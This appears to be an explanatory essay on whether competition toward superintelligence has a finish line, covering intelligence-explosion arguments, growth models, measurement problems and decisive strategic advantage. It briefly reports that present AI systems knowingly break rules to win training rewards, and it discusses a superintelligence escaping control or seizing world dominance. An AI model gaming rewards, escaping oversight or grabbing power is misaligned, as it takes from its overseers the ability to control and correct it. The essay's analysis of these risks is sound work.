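# Competition between rival superintelligences, and whether the AI race has a finish line

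## Who is racing, and what a finish line would have to be

Several companies and at least two states are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do most of the mental work people now do, and some of them intend to go on to build systems far more capable than any person. Politicians, executives and journalists usually call this competition a race. The word suggests a finish line, where the first party to reach it wins and the others can no longer compete.

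In autumn 2026 people disagreed about whether AI has such a point. On 14 September President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (the full post is in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026)). The same month the Harvard economist Jason Furman argued in an interview, Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), that there is no finish line, so nobody can win. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Furman grants that in cybersecurity and military work the second-best system may be no use, but he and Trump still disagree about whether being ahead ever amounts to winning.

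### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as the most competent humans. A chess program or a route planner beats people at only one task. With AGI, a small firm could give one system its tax return, a lawsuit and the wiring plan for a new workshop, and get back work as good as a leading accountant, lawyer or engineer would deliver. Many people use the term more loosely. The Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* refers to matching or exceeding "human-level performance across most cognitive tasks", which an AI could do while falling well short of the best specialists.

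Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. In chess, the world champion has no realistic chance in a match against a good program running on a laptop. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over the best chemist, the best general and the best AI researcher at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

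A controller is the state, company or group whose instructions an AI system follows, so far as it follows any. When a hospital runs a program that books its operating theatres, the hospital is the controller. But the firm that sold the program may be able to change it overnight with an update, and a court may be able to give orders to both the hospital and the firm. Control of advanced AI is layered in the same way. The qualifier "so far as it follows any" is needed because Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that present systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards developers use to train them.

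Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed affects whether a rival can catch up. Suppose one developer is six months ahead. If takeoff lasts five years, the leader is only a tenth of the way through when the rival starts. The rival then has time to watch the leader, copy its methods and hire away its staff. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader reaches superintelligence before the rival starts.

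The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological development would become more than ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed humans at most tasks. These are only opinions from 2023, but they show that a fast takeoff was not a fringe idea among researchers even then.

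### The parties

Furman counts only the United States and China as major players and says Europe has one passable frontier model (a model near the limit of what anyone can build) but is not a contender. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and, as Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), made "dominance in this global race" its primary goal.

China is one of the two main contestants, but its aims are harder to read, and it may not be racing to AGI or superintelligence at all. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But leading in AI is not the same goal as reaching AGI first. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a strategy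 of long-term development, in contrast to Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. Beijing has, however, rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China's government sees such calls as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Refusing to slow down doesn't show what China is aiming for, and public statements would not reveal a secret programme.

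Laboratories also compete within each country, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.AI in China. The technology executive Alvin Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese laboratories put far more effort into fighting each other than into coordinating against America. He adds that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before its sudden rise in January 2025.

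Both governments can nevertheless intervene in how their laboratories release models. Graylin reports that Beijing has pushed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners". The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do in cyberattacks.

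The rivals also supply one another. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its future models on Google's Gemini. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes Google selling its own AI chips to nearly 100 outside customers, while the largest customers of Nvidia, the main supplier of such chips, develop alternatives. Some of this trade crosses the Pacific. Graylin recounts how the American company Cursor presented a coding model as its own when it had adapted Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Most Chinese models still run on Nvidia's chips.

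The companies also have a commercial stake in the national contest. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer traces how technology firms have used the same story to argue for lighter regulation and military contracts, though some of them surely believe it.

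This makes it harder than it seems to say who "whoever" in Trump's slogan would be. If OpenAI reached superintelligence first, Anthropic would have lost to OpenAI, but the United States would have beaten China only if Washington could direct what OpenAI did next. A government might take over the system, the company might become powerful enough to ignore the government, or the system might obey neither.

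By late November 2026 the field was crowded and moving fast. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2), Google (three members of the Gemini 4 family), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) and Alibaba (Qwen4-Max), all between 9 and 18 November. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models in the year from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In late November El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reported a similar warning from OpenAI about 2027. Both companies are describing their own products, and AI that contributes to research still falls short of an intelligence explosion.

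### Three claims in one picture

The image of a finish line joins three claims that can come apart:

1. There is a recognisable threshold.
2. The first party across it gains a lead that its rivals cannot close.
3. The winner can use that lead, and keep it.

Graylin similarly divides the American case for racing into three assumptions: that there is a clear finish line, that America can preserve its lead by denying China computing power, and that the winner takes the whole market. But a lead might last for reasons other than withheld chips and be used for something other than a market monopoly, so the broader versions of these assumptions above are the ones to test.

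One possible finish line is a threshold such as AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A few academics had already argued that AGI was here. If AGI in this loose sense were the finish line, the competition should have ended that month, but Anthropic, Google and Alibaba all released new models within eleven weeks. The line could reasonably be placed later, at superintelligence or at the moment when AI takes over its own development, but anyone who places it there has to say what it consists of and how anyone would know that a project had crossed it. Strictly, only the winner would need to know, but a government that wants to justify a race to its voters needs a line that the public can recognize too.

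A lead that rivals cannot close could come about in two ways. The leader might outgrow everyone else because its AI improves itself faster than the followers' AI does. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the race metaphor, allow that self-improvement could produce a durable lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit the effect. Or the leader might stop the others by force, sabotage or a blockade on chips. The lead would then last because the leader had already used it, so the claim that rivals cannot close the gap depends on the claim that the leader can use its lead.

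The idea of a finish line assumes the most about how the leader would use its lead. Arbel and Tokson write that a lasting military victory would require conquering the rival, permanently destroying its ability to do AI research (and monitoring it continually afterwards), or threatening annihilation so credibly that it submits for good. Each of these requires a government willing to do it and a machine that is able to help and follows orders. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped control might end up at the top of the hierarchy itself, in which case its makers would lose along with everyone else, despite having finished first.

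Earlier technologies show that one of these claims can hold without the others. The atomic bomb had an unmistakable threshold, the first test explosion in July 1945, but the American monopoly lasted only four years and the United States did not use it to prevent a Soviet bomb. The Moon landing was an even clearer finish line. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) says victories in such races "haven't lasted long or meant much". By contrast, Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft among the few technologies in which a lead has held for decades, but there was no single day when crossing a threshold ended that competition.

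A finish line exists only if all three claims are true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the threshold a 70 percent chance, an uncloseable lead a 70 percent chance if there is a threshold, and a usable and lasting victory a 70 percent chance if there is such a lead. The chance of a finish line is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The conditions matter because a very fast takeoff would raise all three figures.

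All of the claims fail for the motor car. Few inventions have changed daily life more, and it also reshaped cities, shops, farming and war, but there is no date on which anyone crossed a finish line. Carl Benz patented his motor car in Germany in 1886, and for years it was a curiosity. The effects came over decades, with cheap mass production, paved roads, filling stations and suburbs. The pioneers did not stay ahead either. French makers had overtaken the Germans by about 1900, American makers overtook the French soon afterwards, Japan passed the United States in 1980, and China became the largest producer in 2009. Ford sold more than half of all new cars in America in the early 1920s and made a great deal of money, but by the early 1930s General Motors was outselling it. At no point could Ford, or the United States, have used its lead in cars to stop other people from making them.

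So a technology can remake the world without anyone winning the race to develop it, and AI's importance is not in itself evidence of a finish line. But if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI systems, as cars never did for cars, the leader's advantage could compound in a way that Ford's never could. The case for a threshold rests mostly on this possibility.

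## What the singularity is, and whether it is a threshold

People who expect AI to take over the work of improving AI often call the result the technological singularity. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, as with 1/x when x is zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to technology in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so fast that human affairs as we know them could not continue. The term has since gained at least three meanings, and only one describes something that one project could do before another.

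### Three meanings

The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

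Somebody has to build the first machine in Good's account, so one party could start an intelligence explosion before the others. But the start is less clear than the word "first" suggests. A machine could be far better than people at designing chips and training software but worse at negotiating a treaty. Such a machine could start the explosion without meeting Good's definition, which requires it to be better than people at both.

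Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued instead, in a 1983 article and again in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), that people cannot foresee what will happen once minds greater than their own exist. A novelist cannot write a convincing character much cleverer than any human, and a forecaster has the same trouble predicting a world run by such minds. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

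His singularity is a limit on what forecasters can know. One party can be the first to build the greater mind, but American and Chinese forecasters reach that limit at the same time. This fits badly with the idea of a finish line, because if nobody can foresee events beyond a certain point, nobody can know in advance that the first party to pass it will have won.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularised the word, uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change across all technology. He extends long historical trends in computing and expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. His curves describe civilisation as a whole, so the singularity in his sense is not something Google could reach before Alibaba. The curves also continue without a break through the arrival of superhuman machines.

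The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorts the uses of the term a little differently. In the loose sense, a singularity is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The core sense, between these two, is Good's idea that each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Only the core sense gives competitors something to race toward, so the case for a threshold depends on whether Good's argument works.

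### Chalmers's argument

Good's reasoning takes up a few sentences. Chalmers turned it into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower bar than AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

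1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

If all three hold, superintelligence will arrive within centuries, a cautious timetable by the standards of the field. Chalmers qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

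Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, and engineers with foresight should be able to do the same much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The premise looks much more plausible now, and most of the dispute has moved to the later premises.

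The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that improving the method improves the product. Machine learning is extendible because a better learning algorithm or a longer training run gives a better system. Ordinary human reproduction is not, since improving the process does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation might not be extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. But Chalmers thinks emulated researchers running on fast computers would soon find an extendible method.

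The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, capability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail is a series in which the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent. Both series start with a 10 percent gain, so an observer could not tell them apart after the first generation.

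Chalmers also answers the objection that there may be no single thing called intelligence that grows. He says the argument needs only a capacity G that improves the ability to create systems with more G, and a second capacity H that people care about and that rises when G does. G might be programming skill, and H might be skill at science or war. Whether H rises with G is a separate question for each H. An explosion in programming skill might bring an explosion in weapons design but hardly any improvement in statesmanship.

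Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivational. People might decide not to build such machines, or forbid one another to build them. But he reports in a footnote that when he put this to cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not stop, because stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. By that reasoning, belief in a race removes the obstacle Chalmers thought most likely.

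### The growth law

The disagreement over proportionality is easier to follow as an equation. Let I be capability and suppose that its rate of growth depends on its present level:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here c sets the overall pace and k measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own improvement. To solve the equation, divide both sides by I^k and integrate from the starting level, I = 1. For any k other than 1 this gives

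I(t) = [1 + (1 − k)·c·t]^(1/(1 − k))

and for k = 1 it gives I(t) = e^(ct), ordinary exponential growth. With c = 1, three values of k lead to very different futures:

| k | I(t) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |

When k is 2, capability goes to infinity at t = 1, and the equation has no value after that. The same happens for every other k above 1, at a different time. Small differences in k have large effects. At t = 10, capability is 1,024 if k = 0.9, about 22,000 if k = 1, and infinite if k = 1.1.

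The threshold at k = 1 is real, but it is a property of the whole process, not a moment within it. The curve for k = 2 has no point at which it takes off, because each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so the curve looks the same from every point on it. A project whose AI research followed this law would cross no threshold before the singularity itself.

The equation reaches infinity, but no computer will be infinitely capable, because matter, energy and the speed of light are limited. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − I/1000) makes growth fade as capability nears a ceiling of 1,000. With k = 2 and one unit of time equal to a year, capability reaches 10 after about 329 days and 100 after about 363. It passes 990 less than six days later and then flattens out. The rise is now finite but still steep, which may be enough to support the idea of a finish line, since a leader could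 complete most of the rise before a rival had begun it.

Serious forecasts have used these curves. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) compares it with a 1960 model in which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to the world's population. The curve fitted the data well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population diverged from the curve decades before that date, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

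Why should k be above 1 at all, if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out? Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the usual answer, which starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. β is positive because later ideas are harder to find. A enters with the exponent 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers stays fixed.

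If the researchers are AI systems and A is the efficiency of their software, doubling A doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. L therefore equals C·A, where C is the amount of computing power, and substituting this into the equation gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and A reaches infinity in a finite time. Raising β to 0.9 lowers the exponent to 0.8, and A no longer does so. An explosion is therefore possible even as ideas get harder to find, provided the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

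Ord adds that this is strictly a labour explosion, in which the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly but their intelligence stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since real systems could also use part of their effort to become more intelligent.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord's main complaint about such equations is that they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, a laboratory trains a model, the model helps design the next one, and the laboratory then has to train the new model. Capability therefore rises in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the "generation time", by analogy with the spread of a disease or a nuclear chain reaction.

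The result changes if capability grows in steps instead of continuously. Take the explosive case, k = 2, but let capability grow once per generation, each time by its own square. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is extremely fast, but capability is still finite after any finite number of steps. If every generation takes six months, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however much each step adds.

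Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generations get shorter quickly enough. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ord proves that a singularity in this setting requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an unlimited one. Generation times that fall only as 1/n, as in the second example, therefore rule out a singularity even if every generation multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. If they fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, tiny and shrinking gains are enough, provided they still add up to an unlimited total.

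How short a generation can get in a real laboratory depends on the feedback loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025): AI can improve AI software, improve chip technology, or help produce more chips. Ord gives examples of generation times for similar kinds of improvement. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding, the ordinary program that feeds it tasks and tools, in seconds. Better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. A successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chips could take decades.

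The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI that repeatedly rewrites its scaffolding will soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improves. Slower loops can produce larger gains, but they require construction and new machinery. A single company could run the software loop on chips it already owns, whereas more or better chips depend on factories, mines and power stations in several countries. If one project can cross a threshold alone, that threshold is almost certainly in software.

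Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero, so he expects any explosion to have phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations are about as short as they can be, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, it levels off under a ceiling, which might come from the laws of physics or might equally come from silicon chips, neural networks or a shortage of training data. An explosion could therefore stop well below the highest possible intelligence, and two explosions could stop at different levels.

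If this is right, the nearest thing to a threshold is the second phase, the months or years when the growth rate rises. It has no sharp beginning, since AI already does part of the work and people will keep doing part of it for a while. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year.

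### Thorstad's doubts and the reply

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts objections to the idea of a singularity into four kinds: doubts about the growth assumptions, bottlenecks such as computing power, limits on what self-improvement can do, and complaints about how people present catastrophic risks. Thorstad's paper covers the first three, and Rendall and colleagues call it one of the two strongest pieces they know of against the idea.

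Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has shown their intelligence would then grow explosively by many orders of magnitude. A claim that extreme starts out improbable and needs a lot of evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

The first is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it yielded less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because vast amounts of extra labour and money made up for a fall in research productivity, which dropped by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the problem lies in the subject matter, so artificial researchers would face it too.

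The next obstacle is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process become infinitely fast and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. There are also physical constraints, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

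That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. Ord explains that chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A program whose rating rises by the same number of points each year therefore multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor each year. Neither scale is the true one, but switching to a logarithmic scale cannot create or remove a singularity, because a quantity goes to infinity exactly when its logarithm does.

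Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers had defended proportionality by arguing that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, when none of the easy discoveries had been made. Even if returns were rising then, they may have fallen since. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design skill are not the same.

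Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson concede some points in their reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version with data on how quickly research effort has improved software in the past. That defense depends on r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. It plays the same role as the ratio of λ to β in Jones's equation, so explosive growth requires r to be above 1.

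The data do not settle whether it is above or below 1. When Kirk-Giannini presented the draft on an online forum, a reader checked its figures against their source, *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), and found a misplaced decimal point. The corrected 90 percent confidence interval for the estimate in question runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both values at which the process fizzles and values at which it explodes.

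The same discussion raised a disagreement that better statistics will not resolve. In the model, doubling computing power doubles the number of useful researchers. One commenter objected that every human researcher adds fresh ideas and a different training and background, whereas copies of an AI are all the same. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava could retrain and specialise, and all would be as good as she is, whereas a firm that keeps hiring has to take less able people. He expects output to grow almost in proportion to the number of copies. The commenter accepted this for a couple of copies, but answered that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and fall into groupthink. Experience with human teams gives little guidance, because none has been made up of copies of one person.

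Rendall and colleagues also single out Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Its title alludes to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The law bears on self-improvement because an AI that improves AI needs a score to judge whether each change helped. Ord notes that much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Even unlimited computing power might then produce a system that is superhuman at checkable tasks and mediocre at the rest.

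Thorstad argues persuasively that nobody has proved the extreme version, but several of his reasons suggest that an explosion would end, rather than that it would never begin. A hundredfold gain that ran into a bottleneck would fall short of what Good predicted but still transform the balance between two rivals. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion, that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but self-improvement could credibly bring large changes in a short time. Researchers inside the laboratories also take the possibility seriously. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), as did two of the field's most eminent academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

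### Whether anyone could see the crossing

Even if an intelligence explosion does come, it can serve as a finish line only if somebody can tell when a project has reached it, and prominent people disagree about whether it has already happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that humanity was already past the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, said the world had entered it on 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its foothills. In October Clark told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year.

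Some of these people are selling something, but there is also an honest reason for the confusion. Altman's essay describes exponential progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Vinge's limit on prediction also depends on where the observer stands. Someone in 1990 could not have foreseen the arguments of 2026 about AI agents, but people who lived through the years between could always see a little way ahead. The limit moved forward with them, like a horizon, so nobody could reach it or race a rival to it. If takeoff were fast enough, events might outrun everyone's ability to look ahead, and the comparison with a horizon would fail.

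Uneven abilities also make it harder to say when the threshold has been crossed. An AI that can do most of a programmer's work may still be unable to learn steadily from experience, as a new employee does. AI might overtake people at programming one month, at chemistry in another, and at running a company years later. Any of these could count as crossing the threshold, and a government would be tempted to choose the one its own laboratories had reached.

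Even a number that goes to infinity may mean very little. Ord gives the example of the average number of tasks that a system completes between failures. At 99 percent reliability it fails once in 100 tasks, at 99.9 percent once in 1,000, and at 100 percent never, so the average becomes infinite. The average has a singularity even though reliability has risen only from 99.9 percent to 100. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, one that comes from the choice of measure. Ord says the same is somewhat true of the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. If it went to infinity, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

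On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with results for OpenAI's new model on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare all models, and 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. A harness is the software that passes the puzzles to the model and manages what it remembers. If a treaty or investor had set the finish line at 90 percent, whether Astra had crossed it would have depended on which harness was used.

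Either number is defensible. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but a customer or an army would use whatever harness worked best. It is harder to dispute that a threshold defined by a test score depends on rules somebody has to write, and that the contestants have strong reasons to fight over those rules.

The other measurement directly concerns self-improvement. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, however, and it did not find a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

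The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 percent of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35. For progress to go twice as fast, Claude would have to make half of the work instantaneous. This arithmetic illustrates Thorstad's bottleneck, but it is rough, because work can overlap and a share of projects is not a share of time. The same arithmetic also implies that going from 90 to 95 percent would double the speed. Progress could therefore speed up modestly for a long time and dramatically near the end, even if AI took over the work at a steady rate.

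So an observer could see the cause of an explosion growing rapidly while its effect stayed small, and not know whether the effect would follow. Better instruments would help only to a limited extent, because growth curves with very different futures can look similar early on. The three in the table above are all between 1.6 and 2 halfway to the moment when one of them becomes infinite. Ord argues more generally that whether growth explodes depends on the whole future of the feedback loop, which can't be determined from measurements over a finite period. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite, however long the pattern continued. A process that looks slow now may still explode later.

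Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training on checkable tasks. These times are more useful to watch than test scores. If the time between generations kept shrinking, from a year to months and then to weeks, outsiders would have good reason to think that the rising phase had begun. If it stayed at four months, a literal singularity would be ruled out, but very fast progress would still be possible. However, the rivals would have to report honestly, and a project that believed it was about to pull ahead would have a strong reason to keep the figure secret.

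## Decisive strategic advantage: a level to reach or a gap to open

An intelligence explosion would be a finish line only if the project that started it could then shut out its rivals. Nick Bostrom calls superiority on that scale a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition.

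People who call for a race seldom use Bostrom's term. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, notes that Dario Amodei speaks of "robust military superiority" and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz equates these with Bostrom's idea, but a country can be far stronger than its opponents without being able to dominate them. Mateusz's own examples include the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Mateusz counts all three as failures, although the United States did remove the Iraqi government, as it had set out to do. Another example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a small tribe with Stone Age tools has driven off everyone who tried to make contact.

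These cases depend partly on whether the stronger side is willing to use its power. India could occupy North Sentinel in a day, but it chooses to leave the islanders alone. Bostrom's definition requires only that the winner could dominate the world, however brutally. The example works only because Mateusz also requires that the winner can impose its values in a morally acceptable way, so a government with scruples would need a larger lead than one without them.

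A decisive strategic advantage differs from a first-mover advantage, which is whatever a party gains by arriving first, such as loyal customers or the chance to set technical standards. Bostrom's definition does not mention arriving first, so a company that started late and then pulled far ahead could have a decisive advantage while the pioneer had none. A market monopoly is not enough either, because a monopolist can set prices but is still subject to law. Bostrom notes that governments might tax, expropriate or break up a leading AI project. If they can do that, the project doesn't have a decisive advantage.

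A party that used such an advantage to take over would create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of the world it governs. It could be a tyrant, a dominant AI, a democracy, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. Countries could therefore form a singleton by treaty, even if none of them had ever been able to dominate the rest.

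A party could also have a decisive advantage and decline to use it. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace summarises Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage. A reader in the discussion suggested that attitudes to risk explain the difference. A government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and destruction, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might accept it.

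### Why a fast takeoff favours a single winner

Bostrom compares how long takeoff lasts with how far apart the leading projects are. A takeoff of hours, days or weeks would be over before the runner-up began its own, as in the earlier example of a developer six months ahead. A takeoff lasting many years would probably leave nobody with an overwhelming lead. If takeoff falls between these extremes, either outcome is possible.

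To estimate the usual gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
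| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

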